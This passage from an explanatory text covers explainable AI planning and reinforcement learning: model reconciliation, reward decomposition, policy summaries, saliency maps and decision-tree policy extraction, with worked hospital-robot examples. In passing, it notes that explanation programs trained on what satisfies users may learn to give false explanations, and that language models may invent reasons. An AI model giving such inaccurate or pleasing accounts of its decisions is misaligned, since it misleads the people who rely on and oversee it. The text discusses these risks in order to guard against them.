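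They write a planning model as M = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where I is the set of facts true at the start and G is the goal. The domain D contains the available actions and the facts that can be true or false. Each action has a cost, a set of preconditions, a set of facts it makes true and a set it makes false. The cost of a plan π in model M, written C(π, M), is the sum of its action costs if π reaches the goal in M, and infinite otherwise. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M.

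Mᴿ is the robot's planning model, and Mᴴ is what the human believes that model to be. The robot's plan π is optimal in Mᴿ, so its cost there, C(π, Mᴿ), equals the lowest possible cost, C*(Mᴿ). The human finds the plan puzzling when C(π, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ), meaning she can think of a lower-cost plan or believes this one will not work.

To compare the models, a program breaks each into single statements, such as "moving has the precondition that the arm is tucked". An explanation is a set of changes to the statements in the human's model, each of which must bring it closer to the robot's. If M̂ is her model after the changes, the explanation is complete when C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂), which means that no plan is better than the robot's plan π according to her updated model.

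Their example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm that can topple if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. It has to carry a block from one place to another. Suppose that every action costs 1. The human expects three actions (pick up the block, move, put it down), but the robot takes four, because it tucks its arm before moving. Their models differ in three facts:

- A: moving requires a tucked arm.
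- B: moving requires a lowered torso.
- C: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot's model contains all three, but the human's contains none. The table shows what follows in her model after she learns each combination of them.

| Facts learned | Her cheapest plan | Robot's plan in her model | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | No |
| A | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 4 | Fails | No |
| C | 3 | 4 | No |
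| A and B | 5 | Fails | No |
| A and C | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| B and C | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 4 | 4 | Yes |

Fact A alone is enough. Once she knows that the arm must be tucked, her three-action plan no longer works, and the robot's plan is the best one left. Fact A is therefore the minimally complete explanation, the shortest explanation that makes the robot's plan optimal in her model.

Suppose she later reads fact B in the manual. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so she thinks the robot has to tuck its arm and then crouch, which makes five actions. The robot's plan now fails in her model, so the explanation no longer works, even though everything she has learned is true.

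A monotonic explanation avoids this because it remains complete whatever other differences the human learns about. The shortest such explanation is called the minimally monotonic explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues give B and C as the answer for the Fetch, and the table shows that adding A changes nothing. A and C also form a monotonic explanation, since adding B changes nothing either.

Both pairs meet the definitions equally well, but A and C are more useful to somebody who has to drive the robot. A person who knows only B and C will think that crouching is enough and may send the robot off with its arm out, whereas a person who knows A and C will tuck the arm. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues cites a study in which users valued formally equivalent explanations differently. A designer should therefore check what else the person will do with an explanation before choosing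 between two of the same length.

### Searching for the shortest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues search through possible versions of the human's model, starting from the one she has now:

1. Put her current model in a queue, with a count of zero changes.
2. Take out a model with the fewest changes and compute its cheapest plan.
3. If the robot's plan costs the same, stop. The changes made so far are the explanation.
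4. Otherwise, create every model that is one further change closer to the robot's, add the new ones to the queue, and return to step 2.

In the Fetch example, the search rejects her current model, then tests A, B and C separately, and A succeeds. When several models have equally few changes, the program first tries those whose changes concern an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the human expects, because other changes cannot affect the comparison between the two plans.

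The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and tries to withhold as many facts as possible. When the facts are A, B and C, the explanation still works without A or without B. It fails without C, so the search discards every option that withholds C. It also fails if A and B are both withheld, so the program can withhold only one fact, either A or B.

The experiments used three standard planning domains, with four test problems in each. The researchers created the human's model by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the robot's, and then counted the facts in each kind of explanation.

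| Domain | All differences | Shortest complete | Shortest monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

The benefit depends heavily on the problem, since a person has to learn far less than the full list in the first two domains but almost all of it in Logistics. People's real misunderstandings are also unlikely to be random deletions, because someone who is wrong about one door may well be wrong about the whole corridor.

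The search slows as the number of differences grows, because n differences give 2ⁿ possible combinations, or 8 for three differences and 1,024 for ten. The program must solve a planning problem for each combination it tests. In BlocksWorld, the easiest of four problems took 2.2 seconds with three differences and 48.4 seconds with ten. The hardest took 18.2 seconds with three, 109.4 with five, 600.1 with seven and 6,849.9 (almost two hours) with ten. A faster computer could handle only a few more differences if each one multiplies the time again.

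A monotonic explanation usually takes longer to find than a complete one. On the BlocksWorld problems in the table, the search took 305 to 1,101 seconds, compared with 12 to 127 seconds for a complete explanation, even though discarding failed options can reduce the number of models to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128. The search was faster in Logistics because withholding almost any single fact made the robot's plan fail, so the search soon ended.

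Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a quicker test for step 3, which avoids computing the most efficient plan. It checks that the robot's plan works in the changed model, that either this plan has become more efficient there or the human's expected plan fails, and that each of the robot's actions makes a later one possible. The results mostly matched those of the exact search. But in two Logistics problems, the quicker test returned three facts where a complete explanation needs five, so it stopped before the human had enough information to accept the plan.

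### What people did with these explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on people in a mock rescue operation. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, while the commander outside has one from before the disaster.

In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot and corrected the commander's map to justify their route. Twelve of them had to make sure the commander would see the route as correct and optimal, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly wrote minimally complete explanations. So people do write such explanations, but mainly when told to be brief. Participants agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added their own comments, and some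 compared the costs of different routes, a comparison that contrastive replanning provides.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgment, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly. They also did well with explanations that covered only the actions in the plan. On some maps, these explanations proved that a route would work but not that it was the best.

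These results show that people can understand corrections to a map, which is probably the easiest case. People can see a blocked corridor on a map, but not a requirement that the robot tuck its arm. The experiment also had no comparison group that judged the routes without explanations. Most importantly, the robot's map was always right and every route worked. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but there were no bad routes to reject, so the experiment could not test whether they relied on the robot too much.

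The order in which people receive the facts may also matter. In *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020), participants had to escape from a damaged nuclear plant while learning one at a time which passages were dangerous. The researchers had trained a program on the order in which other people gave such warnings, and its sequences tended to change the listener's plan gradually. With the learned order, 26 of 27 participants found the correct route, compared with 41 of 48 with a random order and 8 of 12 when the warnings followed distance from the start. The difference between the learned and random orders could easily be chance, and the analysis used only 87 of 163 recruits because the researchers excluded anyone who was too slow or failed a check question. But participants also reported a lower workload with the learned order, and the idea makes sense in the Fetch example,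 where somebody who hears B before C will briefly believe that the robot's plan cannot work.

### Machines whose state changes continuously

The examples so far have separate steps, but a real robot is a hybrid system, which combines discrete choices with continuous quantities such as battery charge and speed. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, extends both contrastive explanation and model reconciliation to such systems. Users can ask about replacing or forbidding an action, moving it before or after a given time, limiting how often it occurs, or changing the order of actions. For each question, the program builds a hypothetical model in which any valid plan has to include the user's change.

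When a planner finds no plan for a hybrid system, either none exists or the planner missed one, and no algorithm can determine which in every case. Sarwar uses bounded reachability analysis, which examines what the system can reach within a fixed limit. If the goal lies outside that region, the program can correctly report that no plan exists within the limit, but it can't rule out a plan beyond it.

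When a person has the wrong idea about why a task is impossible, Sarwar's program looks for a small set of conflicting requirements in which dropping any one removes the conflict. For example, a robot may have to cover 200 metres in five minutes at a top speed of half a metre per second. The trip would take 400 seconds, so the task is impossible. A longer deadline, a shorter route or a faster robot would each solve the problem, and the user can see which of these she is able to change. The published tests measure the alternative plans and the computing time on benchmark problems, but they don't show whether users find the explanations helpful.

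### Knowing what the human believes, and how well she plans

Model reconciliation needs the human's model as an input, but nobody can observe that model directly. If the Fetch's model of its operator wrongly includes C, its explanation may give her only B, and she will conclude that the plan fails. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues describes several ways to handle this. A program can search for one explanation that works for a set of possible human models, or it can infer what the operator believes from the alternative plan she asks about. For example, someone who asks "why didn't you just drive?" probably doesn't know that the arm matters.

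Another approach drops the human's model and learns from examples which information makes people accept an action. The survey points out that a program that learns what satisfies people may learn to give false explanations, whereas the original method only allows statements that agree with the robot's model. A designer who uses this approach should keep that restriction and let the learned part choose only among statements in the robot's model.

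The method also assumes that the human can find the optimal plan once she has the facts. In the rescue experiment, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already optimal on their own map. They may have been cautious because they lost points for mistakes, but they may also have had trouble seeing that the route was the best one. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, concede that people may not be perfectly rational, but maintain that the explanations are still useful in many situations.

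When a planning problem is large, such as scheduling fifteen deliveries for a CoBot, a user who knows every fact in the robot's planning model still cannot tell whether its schedule is the best. Borgo and colleagues argue that model reconciliation does not produce understandable explanations for models this complex. The user can more easily judge a comparison between the robot's schedule and the one she had in mind. Researchers have also tried simplifying the model, or showing which intermediate goal her alternative fails to reach.

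### When the planner's own model is wrong

All of these methods assume that the robot's planning model is correct. This is a reasonable starting point if an engineer wrote and checked the model, but it is much less safe when parts of the model were learned.

Suppose a hospital robot can reach a ward in 60 seconds through a door or in 150 seconds by a detour. Its door classifier wrongly labels the door closed, so the planner chooses the detour. A nurse who has just walked through the door asks why. Using model reconciliation, the robot finds that its model differs from hers only in the state of the door, and it tells her that the door is closed. If she accepts this, the detour becomes optimal in her model, and the explanation is complete and monotonic. It is also faithful, because the label caused the detour, but it has replaced her true belief about the door with a false one.

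Contrastive replanning produces the same mistake. If the nurse asks for a plan that uses the door, the planner will report that none exists, because robots in its model cannot go through closed doors.

A short explanation at least makes the error easy to find, since the nurse can look at the door. Zakershahrak and colleagues note that an explanation may lead to an error report if it shows that the robot's model was wrong. For this to work in practice, the explanation should give the source and age of each fact, for example "the camera classified the door as closed at 14:02". The nurse also needs a way to correct the fact and have the robot plan again.

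Reconciliation will miss an error that the robot and the human share, because it reports only differences. If both assume that a broken lift is working, the explanation will omit it. An engineer can look for such errors by changing the learned facts one at a time and rerunning the planner after each change. Twenty learned facts require twenty runs, and the facts that change the plan are the ones to verify first. This test can miss errors that affect the plan only in combination, but it does not require guessing what anybody believes.

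Learned costs cause a less obvious problem, because a planner that picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost tends to pick one whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose ten routes all take 100 seconds, and the learned estimates are spread evenly between 80 and 120. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 84 on average. If the user suggests another route with an estimate of 100, the robot will report a saving of 16 seconds that does not exist. Comparing the estimates with logged travel times would reveal this error. Until someone has done so, the robot should give each time as a range and describe two routes as about equal when their ranges overlap.

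### Putting the explanation into words

"MOVE_LOC1_LOC2-has-precondition-HAND-TUCKED" is a complete explanation for the Fetch robot, but few operators would want to read it. A language model can easily turn it into "I have to tuck my arm before I can drive". As with narrated routes, the model may also invent a reason, such as "so that I don't hit anyone".

It is safest to let the planning software work out the explanation and use the language model only to phrase it. A developer can test the wording by showing each sentence to people who have not seen the software's original statements and asking them which facts it contains. Any fact they report that the software did not supply is an invention. A fixed template may be better for important messages, such as the reason for refusing an urgent delivery, because there are usually only a few kinds of statement to cover.

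Language models can also translate a user's question into a constraint. Errors here are harder to notice, because the planner will give a correct answer to the wrong question. If the model translates "why not use one truck?" as "load package 1 into truck 1", the user gets the plan that swaps the packages and still uses both trucks. The interface should show her the constraint in plain words, such as "find a plan in which truck 2 stays at A", and let her correct it before the planner runs.

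## Explaining what a learned policy does

A robot that runs a learned policy has no planning model, so an engineer cannot add a constraint and plan again to find out why it turned left. She usually has the policy, the reward used to train it, and a simulator or log that shows how it acts. Researchers have proposed many ways to build explanations from these, but they have tested few of them well. Saulières (2025) counted 238 papers on explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Only 55 included a user study, and only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method.

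In reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and follows its policy afterwards. One common method, Q-learning, corrects its estimate of this value after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of each correction. Suppose a robot values entering a corridor at 5. It enters, loses 1 point for the time this takes, and its best next action has a value of 8. With γ = 0.9, entering now looks worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. With α = 0.1, the robot moves its estimate a tenth of the way from 5 to 6.2, to 5.12. After training, it picks the action with the highest value in each state. Because each action's value is a single number, users can see how the actions rank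 but not why.

### Splitting an action's value into reasons

The reward usually combines several things the designers care about, and reward decomposition keeps them separate. Before training, the engineers list the reward types and have the simulator report each one separately. The agent learns a value Q_c(s, a) for each type c and still chooses the action with the highest total, Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a). A program explains why the agent preferred one action to another by subtracting one action's values from the other's, type by type.

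Suppose a hospital robot carrying a blood sample meets a crowd in a corridor. It can continue slowly or turn back to its base.

| Reward type | Continue | Turn back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +9 | +3 | +6 |
| Collision risk | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| Delay to other jobs | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | +1 | +1 |

The last column answers the contrastive question. The robot continued because the better chance of delivery (+6) outweighed the added risk of a collision (−4) and the added delay (−1).

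With twenty reward types, the column would be too long to read, so a minimal sufficient explanation lists only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the objections. The program adds up the advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds the total of the objections. Here that total is 5, and the delivery advantage alone exceeds it.

The explanation depends on how the engineers divided the reward. If they had split delivery into urgent samples (+4), routine samples (+1.5) and letters (+0.5), the largest advantage would no longer be enough and the explanation would need the two largest, even though the robot would behave exactly the same.

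The short version also omits how close the decision was. If the true difference in collision risk is −5.5 instead of −4, the robot should have turned back. A technician who reads only "because of the delivery" cannot know this, so the interface should also show the largest factor against the chosen action whenever the totals are close.

The bars also don't show why the network predicts a collision penalty of −5 in this corridor. An earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), notes that people need further steps before they can act on explanations of this kind. It also describes splitting the reward before training, which is a problem for a hospital that has already bought its robot. An engineer could still train separate estimates for a finished policy by watching it act. These would describe what tends to follow each action,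 but they would not be the values the robot used to choose.

### What people learned from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested this method on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four map quadrants each turn. The agent had six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that affect a decision. A third saw the game with bars for each reward type, and a fourth saw the game with both the maps and the bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before they saw what it did and why. At the end, they described how it made decisions.

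People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. There was a clear difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

The bars also helped some participants find a fault. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its friends even when it was attacking an enemy, although after training it never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option. During training it had sometimes attacked at random and hit friends, so its values still included penalties for accidents that could no longer happen. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars. A more reassuring explanation, written to fit the agent's behaviour, would have hidden it.

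No explanation consistently helped participants predict the agent's actions, however, and they did not improve with practice. At three of the decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while some people with both tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. A nurse who has ten seconds to decide may therefore do better without the bars, although they may help an engineer who has an afternoon to study them.

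The difference between describing and predicting matters when testing such explanations. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes asking people to choose the agent's next action from a list or to infer its goal. An explanation that mentions the next action would reveal the answer to the first test, but the second would still work.

### Summaries of the moments that matter

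A facilities manager deciding which floors to open to a robot needs to know how it behaves in general. A policy summary shows her a few short clips in which the robot's choice of action matters, since recordings of all its trips would mostly show it rolling along an empty corridor.

The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, measures the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action values:

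I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In an empty corridor, a robot's actions might have values of 7.0, 6.9 and 6.8, so the importance is 0.2. At the top of a staircase, turning away might have a value of 6 and driving on a value of −50, so the importance is 56. As described in *From Actions to Words* (2025), the procedure is:

1. Run the agent in simulation and compute the importance of each state it reaches.
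2. If the summary is full and the new state is more important than the least important one in it, replace that one.
3. Store the steps just before and after each chosen state, so that the viewer sees a short clip.

Choosing states by importance alone can easily produce a repetitive summary, such as five clips of the same staircase. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, which leaves room for less important but different situations.

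Other methods look for critical states, which they define in different ways. One compares the value of the best action with the average of all the actions, whereas HIGHLIGHTS compares it with the worst. Suppose a robot has four actions. In one state, three actions have a value of 6 and one has a value of −50. In another, one has a value of 6 and three have a value of −50. HIGHLIGHTS gives both states an importance of 56. Compared with the average, the first scores 14 and the second 42, because three of the second state's four actions are disastrous. Comparing with the average is more useful to an operator who wants to know where the robot has little room for error.

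Policy summaries have helped people in some experiments, but not reliably. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants judged which rewards an agent prioritized. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped them with a Pacman agent but not with one that drove on a motorway. Reward decomposition helped with both, and adding the clips to it did not improve their judgments overall. This is not surprising, because reward decomposition shows the agent's preferences directly as bars, while viewers have to infer them from the clips.

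A small study in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared five people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips with eight who used a tool for requesting clips of particular behaviour. After two videos, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS viewers had guessed what triggered the behaviour in question, compared with two of the eight tool users. But four of the five HIGHLIGHTS viewers also said they had trouble confirming or rejecting their guesses, while the tool users who found the right trigger could verify it. With so few people this is weak evidence, but it makes sense to start with a summary and then let the manager ask for more clips.

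People also differ in how they predict what the robot will do in situations the clips don't show. One viewer may assume that it will do whatever it did in the most similar clip, and another may infer its goal and predict from that. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) showed in simulations that a summary designed for one way of reasoning works worse with another. Its experiment with people found that participants reasoned differently depending on the context.

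Teams of robots are harder to explain than single robots, because a viewer may see what each robot usually does and still misjudge what they do together. In a study with 20 people, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a summary of how agents coordinate with graphs that showed each agent's most likely tasks separately. Participants answered questions about coordination better with the summary.

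The most serious weakness of HIGHLIGHTS is that it judges importance by the agent's own value estimates. If a robot has never learned that glass doors are dangerous, it will assign similar values to all its actions in front of one, and the summary will leave out the clip in which it drives into the glass. The manager should therefore also see some randomly chosen clips and every accident and near miss in the log.

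Summaries can also make a good agent and a bad one look alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act similarly in their most important states but differ greatly in overall ability. It proposes summarizing the situations in which two policies disagree, which would suit a manager who has to approve a software update.

### Saliency maps and the stories people tell about them

Saliency maps show which parts of an input affect an action. Researchers mostly use them for agents that take images as input. In the perturbation method, a program records the network's output for an image, blurs a small patch, runs the network again and colours the patch by how much the output changed. It repeats this across the image.

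Suppose the network in the robot that slows down outside the pharmacy gives "slow down" a score of 0.90. Blurring a trolley lowers the score to 0.85, while blurring a shiny patch of floor lowers it to 0.30. The map will show a bright spot on the floor. This means only that the output depends on those pixels. An engineer would need other evidence to conclude that the robot mistakes the glare for water.

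Other saliency methods calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel. Still others build a part into the network that weights regions of the image, and then display the weights. For inputs that are not images, such as distances and speeds, engineers often use LIME, which fits a simple formula to the policy's behaviour near one input, or SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs.

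*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers had used saliency maps of game-playing agents. It found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty used a map to propose an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

They then tested three explanations by changing the game itself. This is a fairer test than blurring pixels, which produces images the game could never show, and the network may respond oddly to those images.

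In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The first explanation was the well-known claim that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the top. Saliency maps do light up around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, expecting the bright area to move with the tunnel if the agent was looking for tunnels. Instead, it dimmed when the tunnel moved left and brightened when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

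The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the agent's figure. The researchers froze the displayed score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent then earned less, often because it died early, and how much less depended on the change. The saliency map barely changed. It correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it or when the agent's behaviour would fail.

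In the third test, enemies close to the agent looked brighter than distant ones to the people watching, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no meaningful relation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

These experiments show that a plausible story can fail a simple test, but they cover only two games and one kind of agent, so they cannot show how often such stories are false. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to find hypotheses and stating each one so that an experiment could refute it, in the form "the agent attends to X, has learned R, and therefore does B". The engineer at the pharmacy could write "the robot attends to glare, has learned to treat it as an obstacle, and therefore slows down", and then test this by moving the lamp.

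*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps of agents as mainly an exploratory tool, and identifies only two earlier studies that measured them systematically. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) notes that saliency maps highlight parts of a situation without showing how the policy uses those parts.

It is also hard to check a saliency map when nobody knows how the network works. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) aims to help by giving researchers a complicated system whose workings are fully known. It presents a software version of the Atari 2600 games console that reproduces the original's memory and screen exactly on 64 games and lets saliency methods run on the console itself. If a method attributes a pixel to a particular byte of memory, a researcher can look up whether that is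 correct. A method that fails there would deserve less confidence on a trained agent, but one that succeeds could still fail on a neural network, which works very differently. So far, the paper has shown that the console works for this purpose, but it has not established which methods pass.

A less common method shows a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, the robot could display the same corridor without the glare and report that it would have kept its speed. Saulières found only five papers that use this method. The altered image has to make sense, but one program generated a scene without Ms. Pac-Man to explain why she moved right instead of left.

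### Replacing the policy with a decision tree

With the methods so far, the network still chooses the actions. The alternative is to train a readable program to do the same job. A common choice is a decision tree, which is a series of questions, such as "is the nearest person closer than 2 metres?", whose answers lead to an action.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER for training such trees. It uses the original network as a teacher:

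1. Let the network control the agent for several runs and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action that the network chooses there.
3. Draw a training set from these records, picking states more often if a mistake there would be costly.
4. Train a tree on that set.
5. Let the tree control the agent, and record the new states it reaches. Label them with the network's choices, add them to the old records and return to step 3.
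6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The fifth step is necessary because a tree's mistakes can lead it into situations that never came up in the network's own runs. If the tree drifts towards a wall, for example, it needs training examples of what the network would do beside the wall.

The weight in the third step is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the value of following the network from state s. If the network always picks the action with the highest value, this weight equals the importance measure in HIGHLIGHTS. The staircase above would have a weight of 56 and the empty corridor 0.2, so VIPER would pick a record of the staircase 280 times as often. The tree can then be small, because it uses few questions on choices that hardly matter.

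In the video game Pong, VIPER needed much smaller trees than an older method that treated all mistakes as equally bad. To match the network's perfect score of 21, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions together), while the older method needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and the older method needed 3,459. On a simple task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, three nodes were enough for a perfect score.

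The main purpose of these trees was to make mathematical proof practical. Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong in which a paddle keeps a ball from falling off the screen. A tree with 31 nodes achieved a perfect average over 50 games, but a program that checked every starting position in a given range found one where it could lose. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. A person reading the tree might also have missed this fault. Either adding one question at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed it. With either change, the checker proved in under five seconds that the tree would never lose from any starting position in that range.

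The tree introduced that mistake, which the original network did not make, so proofs and explanations about a tree apply to the network only where the two agree. Suppose a hospital keeps the network in control of its robot and uses a tree to explain it. If the two agree on 99% of decisions and a trip involves 200 decisions, the tree will give a different action from the network's about twice per trip. If the tree controls the robot instead, its explanations are faithful because its own rules choose each action, but the hospital has to test the tree as a new product.

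Trees also cannot always match their teachers. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) trained trees, using a different method from VIPER and limiting their size to 1,024, on ten standard tasks. The average rewards on five of them were:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
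| Running on two legs in a flat plane (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees did well on the simpler tasks and beat a mediocre network at landing, but they lost about half the reward on the two tasks that require coordinating several joints. VIPER had come much closer to the network's reward on a version of the running task (4,014 versus 4,189), but its tree needed 9,757 nodes.

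*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for producing trees too large for people to work through themselves, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action. Some of that size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

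A single decision is easier to follow than the whole tree. A balanced tree with 769 nodes would need only about nine questions to reach an action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to put the path behind a decision into words. People predicted an agent's next action much better with these explanations than without any, and about as well as with explanations from human experts. The path only approximated the agent's policy, so the fluent text could be wrong wherever the tree was.

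Inputs are a further obstacle, because a tree that tested individual pixels would be useless to a reader. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree seven numbers, including the ball's position and speed, instead of the screen image. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes VIPER as limited to problems with few inputs. A robot with a camera would need another network to supply the tree with facts such as "door closed", and that network's mistakes would carry over to the tree, as they would to a planner.

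### Should the model have been readable from the start?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that people should avoid having to explain black box models where they can, by using models that are interpretable themselves. Her first reason is that an explanation may not match the model it describes. If it always agreed with the original model, it could replace that model. If it sometimes disagrees, users don't know when to believe it, and they have two models to check for errors instead of one.

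Rudin argued that for many problems with a modest number of meaningful inputs, black boxes are no more accurate than models people can read, although accuracy is the usual reason given for using them. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as the COMPAS system. She also argued that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Developers who can read a model may also notice errors in the data and end up with a more accurate system.

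Part of this argument also applies to robots. The three-node tree that balances a pole shows that a large network can be unnecessary, and the spacecraft results show that a readable policy may even perform better. Rudin's point about faithfulness holds for any policy, because a separate explanation can always differ from what the network does.

Her point about accuracy is harder to defend for complicated movement. A hospital would not accept a robot that walks half as well just so its engineers can read the code. Her main examples were also single predictions from a table of data, while a robot makes thousands of connected choices from camera images. Researchers keep finding better ways to train small decision trees, so it is unclear how much of the performance gap is permanent, but a buyer has to choose among the policies that exist now.

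Readable policies can also be hard to train directly. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with a method that learns a tree by trial and error. After 200,000 practice runs, the direct method scored 104 out of 200 on the pole task, while VIPER scored the full 200. The comparison covered only one older direct method, and Saulières lists 54 papers that learn readable policies directly, compared with 34 that copy an existing policy. Still, a team may need a black box during development even if it never installs one in a robot.

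There is also no agreed test of whether a policy is readable. A tree with 9,757 nodes may still be hard to read. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) suggests measuring how much time and memory a policy needs, because user studies are expensive. These measures cost less and may help rank similar policies, but even a very small program can be hard to understand. A better test for the hospital would be to give its engineers the tree and a few unfamiliar situations, and see whether they can predict what the robot will do.

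Rudin's argument is strongest as a rule about what to try first. The team should start by trying to build a readable policy, measure how much worse it is than the best network, and use the network only if the difference matters to patients or staff. The team therefore has to justify using a black box, and the choice will differ from one part of a robot to another.

Designers may also be able to use the network only where it is needed. Saulières describes three systems in which a planner chooses among high-level actions and a separate learned policy carries out each one. In a hospital robot, the planner could decide to take the ramp while a network controlled the wheels. A technician could then use the planner to find out why the robot avoided the lift. She would need a saliency map or a tree only to explain how the network controlled the wheels, for example if the robot scraped a wall.

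## Making intentions visible while the system acts

Designers can plan a robot's behaviour so that people can tell what it is doing just by watching. A visitor who meets a robot in a corridor has only a second or two to understand it, so she learns mostly from the way it moves. If it drifts left early, she knows to pass on the right. A saliency map takes longer to study, so it better suits someone like a technician investigating why the robot scraped a wall.

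### Predictable, legible and explicable

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together. A straight reach is predictable, but at first it looks much like a reach for the left-hand cup. A reach that swings out to the right is more legible but less predictable, because someone who knew the goal would not expect the swing. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare legible motion to handwriting, since people write more clearly for others than in a diary.

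A plan is explicable if it is close to what the observer expects the system to do, given what she believes about its abilities. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. Closing the blinds and switching off the lights would both make sense to her, even if she couldn't have predicted which the robot would choose. Breaking the light bulbs might be easiest for the robot if it has trouble moving around, but it would baffle anyone who didn't know that.

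The terms vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues call a plan predictable when people can guess its next task, which they say is analogous to legibility in Dragan's work. Checking whether the observer already knows the goal helps when comparing studies.

### How an observer infers the goal

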